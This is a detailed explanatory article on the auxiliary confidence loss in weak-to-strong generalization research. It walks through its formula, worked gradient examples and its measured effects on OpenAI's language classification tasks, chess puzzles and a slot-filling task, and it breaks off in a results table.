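# Where the auxiliary confidence loss helps, does nothing or hurts in weak-to-strong experiments

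## What is the auxiliary confidence loss, and how is its effect measured?

Weak-to-strong generalization experiments test how well a capable AI model learns a task when its only labels come from a less capable one. They began at OpenAI in December 2023 with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) finetuned large language models on the predictions of much smaller ones. (Finetuning is further training, on a particular task, of a model already trained on a large body of general text.) The auxiliary confidence loss is one of the methods they tried for improving the results. A loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and this one moves the larger model partly toward the supplied label and partly toward its own current answer. On language classification tasks, with the widest gap between the two models, it raised the typical share of the performance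 gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The experiment stands in for a problem that lies mostly in the future. Developers steer their models largely by having people rate outputs and then reinforcing the ones rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code, where no human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run. In the experiment, a small model takes the place of the human and a larger model takes the place of the superhuman system. Researchers can already measure both models against known answers.

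### The three models

Each experiment needs a dataset with true labels and three rounds of training.

1. **The supervisor.** Researchers finetune a small pretrained model on true labels, then run it on examples held out from its training and keep its predictions. These predictions are the weak labels. For the language tasks OpenAI's team split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other. They kept the labels soft, meaning that a label is a probability such as 0.3 and not a flat "no".
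2. **The student.** They finetune a larger pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. Doing this with the ordinary training loss and nothing added is naive finetuning, the baseline for everything that follows.
3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is an estimate of how well the student's model can do the task under good supervision.

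The true labels in the third step would not exist in the situation that the experiment imitates. They serve only to grade the result.

Naive finetuning trains the student to copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels would produce perfect imitation and no gain. The student might still outperform the supervisor, because a large pretrained model has often learned most of what a task requires before anyone finetunes it. The labels are then needed mainly to indicate which task the experimenter has in mind, and fairly inaccurate labels may be enough for that.

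A small supervisor's errors depend on the example rather than occurring at random, so they can form a pattern, and a student that is good at finding patterns can learn it along with the task. The confidence loss is Burns and colleagues' attempt to train the student to pick up the supervisor's intent without its mistakes.

The same paper lists two weaknesses in the analogy, both of which make the experiment easier than the real problem. Pretraining text contains a great deal of human-level work on tasks like these, so the relevant ability may be easier to elicit from today's models than superhuman ability would be from future ones. A future model will also probably represent in detail how people behave, which could make human errors easier for it to imitate than a small language model's errors are for today's models.

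### Performance gap recovered

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test examples right and the strong ceiling gets 90%, a gap of 30 points. A student at 67.5% has gained 7.5 of those points over its supervisor, so its PGR is 0.25. A student at 84% has gained 24, so its PGR is 0.80. Matching the supervisor gives a PGR of 0, and matching the ceiling gives 1. PGR can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. For example, a student at 55% would have a PGR of about −0.17.

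Because PGR is a ratio, it puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale, which lets researchers take a median over many datasets. But it doesn't show how many points of accuracy a given score represents, and it becomes unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling perform similarly. It also depends on how performance is measured. Burns and colleagues use accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The same three models can have different PGRs under these two measures.

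The definition has otherwise not changed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the three steps and the formula as the starting point for a new method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, uses PGR on held-out data as the score that a team of AI agents had to raise.

A second measure, agreement, is the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. It helps show where a gain comes from. At 100% agreement, the student has the supervisor's accuracy and its PGR is 0. A student can only beat its supervisor by disagreeing with it. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, a student that reaches 84% must disagree with it on at least 24% of the test examples, and on more if some of its disagreements are mistakes. Naive finetuning penalizes disagreement on every training example,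 which conflicts with the experimenter's hope that the student will beat its supervisor.

### The loss

Burns and colleagues define the confidence loss, in an appendix, as a weighted sum of two terms:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂_t)

CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for classification. For a task with two classes, a prediction f and a target y, it is −[y · log f + (1 − y) · log(1 − f)], and it is smallest when f equals y. The other symbols, for a given training example, are these:

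- f is the student's probability that the example is positive.
- f_w is the weak label, the supervisor's probability for the same thing.
- f̂_t is the student's hardened prediction: 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 if it is not.
- α is the confidence weight, between 0 and 1.

The first term is the naive finetuning loss, scaled down. The second term uses the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no, as a label. At α = 0 the second term vanishes, leaving only the naive finetuning loss, which is the baseline.

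Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms collapse into one:

L = CE(f, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t)

Training with the confidence loss is equivalent to ordinary training on altered labels. Each label is a blend of the supervisor's probability and the student's current answer. The blend is recomputed at every step, so the labels change as the student's answers change.

The idea draws on entropy minimization, from Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), and on self-training methods such as Lee's *Pseudo-Label*, which uses a network's most probable class as the label for unlabeled data. It most closely resembles the "hard" bootstrapping in Reed, Lee and colleagues' *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014). That method, devised for image datasets with unreliable labels, blends the given label with the model's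 top class in the same way.

Rounding the student's answer matters more than it may seem to. In the code that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the hardened prediction counts as a fixed target, so training moves the student toward the target and never the target toward the student. If the unrounded probability took its place as a fixed target, the second term would exert no pull whatever, because the student already sits exactly where that target is. The only effect would be to weaken the supervisor's label by the factor 1 − α. Rounding puts the target at 0 or 1, beyond the student's current position, and so creates a steady push toward greater confidence. (If the unrounded target is allowed to move along with the student, the second term becomes a penalty on uncertainty, as EleutherAI notes, and that also pushes toward confidence.)

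Burns and colleagues also tried simpler terms that push the student's probability away from 0.5. These generally did worse than the version above in finetuning.

OpenAI's team set the rounding threshold t separately for each batch, the small group of examples that the model processes in one training step, so that exactly half of the batch lands above it. Their language tasks use batches of 32, so the 16 examples with the highest probabilities become 1 and the other 16 become 0. This prevents a failure that a fixed threshold of 0.5 would allow, in which a student that leans toward "yes" rounds everything to "yes" and then trains itself to lean further.

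The student's "own answer" to an example also depends on the rest of the batch. A probability of 0.8 becomes a hard label of 0 if more than half of the batch scores higher. The rule also relies on outside knowledge that the two classes are equally common, which was true of these datasets because the researchers had balanced them. For unbalanced data, they recommend working out the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions. They describe the balancing as practical only when there are few classes. They report that it made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but brought a significant improvement in a few settings.

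The weight α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum during a warm-up that takes up the first 20% of training, then stays there. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others, so any difference between the two groups may be partly due to α. The language runs make two passes through the data, so their warm-up ends 40% of the way through the first pass. The weight may start low because the student's answers carry little information about the task before it has seen many labels. Grandvalet and Bengio had already suggested raising the corresponding weight gradually in their own method, to keep training from settling into a poor solution early. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), which compares several losses, counts the need to tune the warm-up carefully as a drawback of this one.

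### One example worked through

The two models might disagree on a training example, with the supervisor giving a weak label of 0.3, which favors "no", and the student giving a probability of 0.8. Because 0.8 is above the batch threshold, it hardens to 1.

Each training step depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the student's logit changes. The logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logit is the prediction minus the target, a result that *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) derives in a more general form. The training step lowers the student's probability if the gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative.

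| Confidence weight α | Blended target | Gradient (0.8 − target) | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.30 | 0.50 | strong push toward the weak label |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | mild push toward the weak label |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.025 | slight push away from the weak label |

At α = 0.5, the pull toward the supervisor has lost 70% of its strength. At α = 0.75, it has reversed, so a training example whose label leans "no" makes the student slightly more certain of "yes". With these numbers, the reversal happens at an α of about 0.71, which the largest students reach just before the warm-up ends.

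The target column shows that at α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, still a "yes", and the student's probability on this example drifts toward that target if its hardened prediction stays at 1. This holds however confident the supervisor is, because the target is then 0.5 plus half the weak label, which cannot fall below 0.5. So once the warm-up is over, the hardened prediction determines which side of 0.5 each target falls on, and the weak label determines only how far from 0.5 it is. A label can still overturn the student's answer indirectly, by pulling the example's probability down until it falls in the lower half of its batch, or through what the student learns from other examples. Labels have more influence during the warm-up. In this example, the target stays below 0.5 until α reaches about 0.29, a little over halfway through the warm-up for a student whose maximum α is 0.5.

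These weights are large compared with those in the earlier work. According to *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019), Reed and colleagues gave the model's own hardened answer a weight of 0.2. In the example above, that would put the target at 0.44 and the gradient at 0.36, so training would still push the model toward the label.

The loss also affects training when the two models agree. If the weak label were 0.7 and the student's probability again 0.8, naive finetuning would pull the student down toward 0.7. With the auxiliary loss at α = 0.5, the target would be 0.85, so the student would become more confident than either model was.

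This arithmetic doesn't use the true answer. When student and supervisor give different answers to a two-class question, exactly one of them is right, but the gradients are the same whichever it is. If the example is positive, the supervisor is wrong and the confidence loss helps protect the student from its mistake. If the example is negative, the label was leaning the right way, and the loss hinders the correction of the student's error or, at the highest weight, makes the error slightly worse. Reed and colleagues saw this danger in their own version and warned that too much skepticism toward the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

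## How much did the loss help on OpenAI's language tasks, and at which model sizes?

OpenAI's team tested the confidence loss most thoroughly on 22 language datasets, using many sizes of supervisor and student. The loss slightly lowered accuracy for small students, but it typically recovered most of the performance gap when the smallest supervisors trained the largest students.

### The datasets and the models

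Burns and colleagues list all 22 datasets, which are public benchmarks. Some test reading comprehension (BoolQ, DREAM, QuAIL) or everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa). SciQ and OpenBookQA contain science questions. SST-2 and Twitter Sentiment test whether a model can tell positive text from negative, and CoLA tests whether it can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Four more come from ETHICS, a collection of short moral judgments.

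The team turned every dataset into yes/no questions. For multiple-choice items, they paired the question with one candidate answer at a time and had the model judge whether it was correct. They aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples from that class until the two were equal. Guessing therefore scores 50% on every task. They kept examples that share a question or passage in the same half of the data, so the supervisor never trained on the true answer to a near-copy of something it later labeled.

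Balancing the classes suits the confidence loss, which sets its threshold so that half of the examples fall on each side. When classes were highly unbalanced, the simpler confidence terms that Burns and colleagues tried gave negative results. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in related methods that elicit answers from a model without labels. In one test, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. They did poorly even when half of the training sequences were safe, and often did worse when 99% or all of them were safe. Canavan and colleagues tested no weak-to-strong methods, though they say these rely on similar confidence losses. Their evidence is therefore indirect, but it is a reason for caution about applying OpenAI's results to tasks such as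 spotting rare dangerous actions.

The models are all base models from the GPT-4 family, with no training beyond pretraining. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ greatly in pretraining compute, which is the measure of size throughout. In the charts in the 2024 conference version of Burns and colleagues' paper, the scale for supervisors runs from a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute to a tenth of it. The students go up to GPT-4 itself.

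The family does not include OpenAI's earlier released models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is presumably a small member of the family that performs about as well as GPT-2, but the team don't say which one.

To get yes-or-no answers from a text-generating model, OpenAI's researchers replaced its final layer with a smaller one that has two outputs, initialized with the model's existing weights for writing "0" and "1". They trained for at most two passes through the data. In the weak-to-strong runs, they stopped early based on how accurately the student reproduced the weak labels on a separate validation set. Stopping at the highest true accuracy would have required true labels. Stopping based on weak labels favors versions of the student that agree with the supervisor, even though the confidence loss is meant to let the student disagree.

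A new method can look better than it is if its inventors tune it on the same tasks and models they report. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, and held out GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets. They acknowledge, though, that they checked students against true labels many times during development. The best-known result has GPT-4 as the student, so it tests whether settings chosen on smaller models carry over to a larger one. It is a less clean test of whether they carry over to new datasets, because the reported medians pool the tuning datasets with the held-out ones. Readers can compare the two groups only by eye, using the charts for individual datasets, where the tuning datasets are numbers 5 to 12.

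### From about 25% to nearly 80%

The auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student.

A median of nearly 80% means that at least 11 of the 22 datasets did that well or better, but the rest could have scored any amount lower. The median rose by about 55 points, but the typical gain on a single dataset may be different, because the datasets in the middle of the ranking under naive finetuning may not be the ones in the middle under the confidence loss.

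In connection with a side experiment on nine of the datasets, Burns and colleagues also report averages of around 0.2 for naive finetuning and 0.8 with the loss. These averages agree with the medians, which is somewhat reassuring because a few very bad results affect an average more than a median. However, seven of those nine datasets were among the eight used for tuning.

In the paper's abstract, Burns and colleagues put a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor "close to GPT-3.5-level performance". In OpenAI's announcement, they place it slightly lower, "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". In both descriptions, the student is far above its supervisor but still short of GPT-4 trained on true labels.

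The gain does not seem to come from restraining training in general. On the language tasks, the team found no significant improvement from several standard methods for keeping a model from fitting its labels too closely, including stronger weight decay, dropout, and updating only a small number of parameters. A loss designed for random label noise did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, brought only small improvements. These experiments were preliminary, and the team note that they did not fully tune each method, so the comparison somewhat favors the confidence loss.

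#### Why the baseline is sometimes 25% and sometimes about half

The paper's introduction gives a different figure for naive finetuning. Burns and colleagues write there that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when it trains on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The figure with the loss is the same in both places, but the baseline is about 50% in the introduction and about 25% in the other.

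The most likely explanation is that the two baselines involve different supervisors. The 25% is for the smallest supervisor in the experiment, and the GPT-2-level model is probably a larger one. This would fit the other results for naive finetuning, in which PGR rises with the size of the supervisor. PGR was a little over 20% for very weak supervisors with far larger students, and often above 50% for the largest students. If the GPT-2-level model were the smallest supervisor, the two baselines would contradict each other.

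The loss added about 55 percentage points of performance gap recovered (PGR) in the most extreme pairing of supervisor and student, and about 30 in the pairing that the paper's introduction describes. Quoting "from 25% to 80%" as the effect on GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor probably combines the baseline from the first pairing with the description of the second.

### The effect at other sizes

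The main chart plots results against student size, with a separate curve for each supervisor. Dotted lines mark naive finetuning and triangles mark the confidence loss. The team gave exact numbers for very few of these points, so for most of them we can read only the direction and rough size of the effect.

| Student | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Smallest | about 25% of the gap | nearly 80% |
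| GPT-4 | GPT-2-level | about half | nearly 80% |
| Largest | Large, so the gap is small | often above 50% | little help, sometimes worse |
| Smaller | Smaller still | no single figure | slightly worse than naive |

Burns and colleagues report that the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students. They don't say how much worse, or at what student size the loss starts to help.

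They also report that the loss sometimes fails to help, or does harm, when the capability gap between supervisor and student is small. This overlaps with the result for small students, whose gap is always fairly small because their supervisors have to be smaller still. But a large student can have a gap of any size. With GPT-4 as the student, the gap is small if the supervisor has a tenth of its compute and very large if the supervisor has a ten-millionth. The large gains appear only in the second case, so a large student is not enough for the loss to help, and the supervisor also has to be much weaker.

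Moving to a larger supervisor reduces the gain in two ways. Naive finetuning already recovers more of the gap, leaving less for other methods to add, and the gap is also smaller in accuracy points. Suppose the strong ceiling is 90%. With a supervisor at 60%, raising PGR from 25% to 80% adds 16.5 points of accuracy. With a supervisor at 80%, raising it from 50% to 80% adds 3 points.

The quality of the supervisor also seems to matter less with the loss. If the GPT-2-level model is larger than the smallest supervisor, then replacing the smallest supervisor with it roughly doubles the PGR of naive finetuning, but the PGR with the loss stays at nearly 80%. One would expect this, since the loss's targets depend so heavily on the student's own answers. This property is useful for getting good work out of a strong model under very poor supervision.

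The team also tried training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but it too stopped helping as they improved, once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Very inaccurate labels may leave room for many kinds of correction, and the confidence loss may be the most effective one the team tried.

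### The weight changed along with the size

Burns and colleagues gave the largest students the higher confidence weight, a maximum α of 0.75 against 0.5 for the rest.

This is a substantial difference. Suppose the supervisor is certain of "no" and the student's hardened prediction is "yes". The target probability of "yes" is then 0.5 for a smaller student, which favors neither answer, and 0.75 for one of the largest students, which still favors "yes".

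The largest students may have gained the most because of their size or because they were trained with a different weight on the loss, and the published results don't separate these two causes. Training students of every size at both weights could separate them, but OpenAI's team reports no such runs. The team also doesn't explain how it chose the 0.75 weight for the largest students, which is puzzling because it tuned only on smaller models.

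It's also unclear which models count as the largest. In a chart from the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues list nine model sizes, and the second largest has about one fortieth of GPT-4's compute. If the language experiments used the same models, the higher weight might apply only to GPT-4 or also to one or two others. With steps this large between sizes, a change of weight at the last step could easily be mistaken for an effect of scale.

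The comparison between supervisors does not have this problem, because each student's weight is the same whichever supervisor provides the labels. The largest students still gained much more from the loss when their supervisors were very small, so there is still evidence that the loss works best when the student is much larger than its supervisor. It is less certain that GPT-4 would have gained as much at a weight of 0.5.

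The same uncertainty applies to the harm to small students. At a weight of 0 the method is identical to naive finetuning, so a low enough weight would remove their disadvantage. The published result shows that 0.5 was too high for them, at least with the other settings used. In practice, users would have to choose the weight without true labels to check it against, and the team give no rule for choosing it beyond their two values.

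### Differences between datasets

The team also published an accuracy chart for each of the 22 datasets. They report that the loss improved performance "dramatically" on most datasets and recovered nearly all of the performance gap on many, even with the smallest supervisors. It helped little or did harm in some settings. They don't say how many datasets or settings fall into each group.

The same increase in PGR can mean very different gains in accuracy on different datasets, which the medians don't show. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues plot one dataset on a scale from 80% to 90% accuracy and several others on scales from 50% to 90%. If the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling filled the whole scale, raising PGR from 25% to 80% would add 5.5 points of accuracy on the narrower scale and 22 on the wider one.

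Some of the failures come from the narrow gaps described above. Others come from datasets with inverse scaling, where larger models eventually do worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels. On these datasets, the strong ceiling falls as the student grows, so there is less to recover. The confidence loss also reinforces the student's own answers, which are less reliable here.

PGR becomes hard to interpret in these cases. If the supervisor scores 70% and the strong ceiling has fallen to 72%, a student at 69% has a PGR of −0.5, and each point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. If the ceiling falls below the supervisor, the denominator is negative, so a student that does worse than its supervisor gets a positive PGR. But the charts for individual datasets plot accuracy, so this problem can't explain the cases where they show the loss doing worse than naive finetuning.

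Researchers can check for inverse scaling under true labels by comparing models of several sizes on any task that has true labels. This is much harder on tasks that no human can grade, which are the kind the method is eventually for, because a developer might not know whether the largest model's own answers were better or worse than those of the next-largest model.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which tasks the loss failed on, because the team replaced the dataset names in its charts with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. The numbers stay the same from chart to chart, so a reader can follow dataset 12 through several experiments. But readers can't tell whether the loss failed on the ETHICS datasets, which might have to do with disputed answers, or on CoLA, which would suggest something about grammar. Researchers elsewhere have had to gather their own results with other models.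 EleutherAI tried several changes to the training method on open models, and this loss was the only one that showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

### When the supervisor's answer is easy to copy

In the side experiment on nine datasets, Burns and colleagues made it easy for the student to copy its supervisor. They added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", as though it were a user's opinion, and then asked the model what it thought. Training on the weak labels then rewards the student for repeating that verdict.

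Almost all of the recovery disappeared in this setting. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003 with naive finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss. The second margin is more than twice the average it applies to, so the average over the nine datasets doesn't establish that the loss helped. The team do report that the loss beat the baseline and achieved a meaningful recovery on several of the datasets.

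This experiment is deliberately extreme, since real supervisors don't usually attach their answer to the question. But it suggests that the 80% figure depends on the supervisor being hard for the student to imitate, which may not hold for future models.

### Comparison with prompting

Prompting a large language model, which means describing a task in its input text, can often get it to do the task without finetuning. If prompting works as well as finetuning with the confidence loss, then the loss is a roundabout way to elicit abilities that prompting can already elicit easily.

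Burns and colleagues made the comparison on seven tasks. Four were the question-answering datasets CosmosQA, QuAIL, SciQ and Social IQa, and the other three were the justice, deontology and virtue parts of ETHICS. Each task had its own short prompt. The SciQ prompt introduces a science question and an answer, and the model has to output 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only that prompt and the item to be judged. Five-shot prompting adds five labeled examples.

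They first tested prompting with true labels. Both kinds of prompting gave poor accuracy at most model sizes but improved drastically among the larger models. At the largest sizes, five-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. GPT-4 evidently already had much of the ability these tasks require, and five examples were often enough to elicit it.

Next, they let the supervisor label the five examples in the prompt. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, as expected, since a supervisor that is right 60% of the time mislabels two of the five on average. Results improved with better supervisors. Small students did poorly with this method compared with naive finetuning. For the largest students, it matched or beat finetuning, although finetuning can use a whole training set of weak labels and the prompt contains only five.

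Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues add that its lead was significant at small and intermediate model sizes. This is little evidence for the loss itself, because prompting was weak at those sizes and naive finetuning beat it too. The comparison is more informative at the largest sizes, where prompting was stronger and the loss had a smaller lead.

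This makes the main result look less impressive. For the largest students, naive finetuning on weak labels is a fairly weak baseline if a prompt with five unreliable examples can sometimes beat it. Wherever the prompt does better, the confidence loss has a smaller advantage over the best simple alternative than over naive finetuning. The team show the comparison only as average curves over the seven tasks, so we can't tell exactly how much smaller.

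Prompting may have had an unfair advantage, however, because similar tasks probably appeared in the models' pretraining data. The team consider this highly likely for simple science questions like those in SciQ. They suspect this helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has already seen. If they are right, prompting would fall further behind on tasks that are new to the model. The confidence loss might also do worse on such tasks, since it relies on the student's own answers being good.

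## What is known about the loss on chess puzzles and other tasks where the model generates an answer?

In OpenAI's chess puzzle task, the model has to write its answer instead of judging whether a given answer is right. Burns and colleagues don't report results for the confidence loss on this task, though EleutherAI later described the loss as ineffective there. More direct evidence comes from another team, which tested the loss on a different task with written answers and found no overall benefit.

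### The chess experiment

The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess. Each consists of a position and the best sequence of moves from it, but the model has to give only the first move. Burns and colleagues present the position as the list of moves that led to it, because GPT-4's pretraining data contains chess games in that format, and the model continues the list. In one easy example, the correct move is "Qxc1+", meaning the queen captures on c1 and gives check.

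The team trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with true answers, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more. The labels were hard, meaning that each was a single move, which the supervisor produced by greedy decoding (taking the most likely next piece of text at every step). They therefore didn't show how confident the supervisor was in each move. Training ran for five passes through the data with no early stopping.

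Naive finetuning worked well only when the supervisor and student were close in size. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap was small, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks.

When the supervisor was much weaker, large students sometimes found fewer correct chess moves after finetuning than they had straight after pretraining. The weak labels had damaged an ability the students already had, and the confidence loss is meant to limit this kind of damage.

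The difference between the chess and language results may be partly due to training settings. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used soft labels, fewer passes over the data and early stopping, all of which give a student less opportunity to learn its supervisor's mistakes. They don't report chess runs with these settings, so the effect of the settings is unknown.

### Training through intermediate models

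The best method on chess was bootstrapping, which replaced one large step from supervisor to student with three smaller ones, because naive finetuning worked when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. The supervisor labeled puzzles for a slightly larger model, that model labeled puzzles for a still larger one, and that one labeled puzzles for the final student.

Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. With naive finetuning, accuracy leveled off as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles, so the whole chain used three times as many weakly labeled puzzles as a single step. Some of the gain could come from the additional data, although each model trained on only 50,000 puzzles.

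A later experiment with open models found a smaller benefit. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models on chess puzzles, starting with a supervisor of 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a common measure of its size). They compared training each student directly on the supervisor's labels with passing the labels up through a chain of models. The chain raised accuracy from 27.0% to 30.1% for the 4-billion-parameter student, from 33.7% to 34.2% for the 8-billion one and from 38.1% to 39.1% for the 14-billion one.

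### Did OpenAI test the confidence loss on chess?

Burns and colleagues plot results with the confidence loss for the language tasks but not for chess. Either they tried the loss on chess and it failed, or they never ran it.

One chart in the paper shows the best method for each type of task. For chess, with GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor, the best method is bootstrapping. If the team tested the confidence loss on this pairing, the loss must have done worse than bootstrapping, but it could still have beaten naive finetuning.

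"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" states that none of its methods works consistently in all settings. The confidence loss hurt small students on the language tasks, which is enough to make that statement true, so we can't infer from it how the loss does on chess.

Two remarks in the appendices of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggest that the researchers never ran the main confidence loss on chess in its published form. They describe its class-balancing step as practical only when there are few classes, and they suggest that a different loss, the product loss, might be adapted to tasks with generated answers. They seem to have regarded the main loss as a method for classification.

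EleutherAI says Burns and colleagues found the loss effective on language tasks "but not chess". EleutherAI doesn't cite a specific result and ran no chess experiments, so its remark isn't independent evidence that the loss failed on chess.

Burns and colleagues did try a method with a similar name on chess, which may add to the confusion. "Confidence thresholding" selects training examples by the supervisor's confidence and, unlike the confidence loss, does not use the student's own predictions. Its results on chess were much the same as on the language tasks.

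### Why the loss doesn't carry over directly

The threshold in the published loss is set using two classes of known size. A chess position can allow dozens of moves, and the available moves differ from puzzle to puzzle. There is no expected share of puzzles whose answer is a particular move, such as "Qxc1+", so the threshold can't be set this way.

The simplest replacement is to treat the student's most probable move as its hardened prediction. But when there are dozens of possible moves, even the most probable one can be fairly unlikely. Suppose the student gives its top move a probability of 0.30, the correct move 0.25 and the supervisor's move 0.10. Naive finetuning would lower the probability of the top move and raise that of the supervisor's move. With a confidence weight of 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 for each of those two moves, so training raises the probability of both and lowers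 that of the correct move.

In chess, the weak supervisor and the student can disagree and both be wrong, which can't happen with two classes. When both are wrong, the loss reinforces the student's wrong move alongside the supervisor's. Even if the student's probabilities are accurate, a top move with a probability of 0.30 is wrong 70% of the time.

Answers of several tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time) cause another problem. In ordinary finetuning, the student predicts each token of the label after seeing the label's earlier tokens. Suppose the supervisor's answer is a queen move and the student would have moved a rook. Once the student has seen the "Q", it predicts the token that best continues a queen move. Reinforcing that prediction strengthens a move that the student would not have made.

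Researchers could avoid this by having the student write its own complete answer and then training it on both answers. Hardening then means training the student to copy its own output.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) includes a similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the student. The researchers had no access to its weights, so they couldn't train it with a custom loss. As a substitute, they paired every training question with two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model.

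Accuracy improved, but the student picked up less of the style it was supposed to learn from its teacher. This is a drawback when the teacher's labels contain something the student can't supply itself, such as how people want it to answer. However, the experiment is only a rough guide to the confidence loss, because that loss gradually increases the weight on the student's predictions and updates them throughout training.

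### The product loss

The product loss multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These become the targets for training. For a yes/no question, with f as the student's probability of "yes" and f_w as the supervisor's, the target is:

target = (f · f_w) / (f · f_w + (1 − f) · (1 − f_w))

If the student's probability is 0.8 and the weak label is 0.3, the target is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.63 = 0.17, compared with 0.50 for naive finetuning and 0.15 for the confidence loss at a weight of 0.5.

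The pull toward the supervisor gets weaker as the student becomes more confident. At a student probability of 0.99, the same weak label gives a target of about 0.98 and a gradient of 0.01. But a weak label below 0.5 always puts the target below the student's current probability, whereas the confidence loss can push the student further from the label.

Burns and colleagues thought the product loss might suit generated answers because each example's target is independent of the rest of the batch. They tested it only in preliminary experiments on language tasks. It consistently beat naive finetuning on two of them but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. Using the geometric mean of the two probabilities instead of their product brought no improvement. That may be because the geometric mean, like naive finetuning, keeps pushing the student until it matches the weak label.

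Later results on classification are more favorable to the product loss. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares the two losses on three datasets, each with two supervisors and a 14-billion-parameter student. In four of the six comparisons, their results were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The product loss was 1.2 points worse on BoolQ with the weaker supervisor and 1.6 points better on CosmosQA with the stronger one. The results have no error ranges, so differences this small may be due to chance.

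The product loss would have made no difference in OpenAI's chess experiment unless the team had also changed the labels to include the supervisor's probabilities for several candidate moves. The experiment used hard labels, which give every move except the supervisor's a probability of 0. Multiplying by 0 removes those moves from the target, whatever probability the student gives them, so the target is the same as in naive finetuning.

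Those probabilities can be informative. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students only on the chess puzzles where the supervisor was most confident in its move. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 36.9% accuracy, up from 27.0% with a random selection of puzzles, but the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell slightly, from 38.1% to 37.5%.

### A direct test on generated answers

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the confidence loss on slot filling in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*. In this task, the model reads a request to a home assistant and writes out the details the assistant needs. For "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", it should label "3 and 45 pm" as the time. There are more than 50 types of detail, and the values can be any words in the request.

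The team trained five supervisors on 2,000 requests and had each label another 2,000. The student was Llama-2-7B. They scored answers with SLU-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for values that are nearly right. The strong ceiling was 0.748. The students' scores below are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student, naive finetuning | Student, confidence loss |
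|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.660 | 0.687 ± 0.011 | 0.673 ± 0.012 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.665 | 0.660 ± 0.059 | 0.696 ± 0.009 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.680 | 0.702 ± 0.007 | 0.691 ± 0.022 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.651 | 0.690 ± 0.021 | 0.684 ± 0.021 |
| TinyLlama | 0.676 | 0.667 ± 0.006 | 0.658 ± 0.016 |

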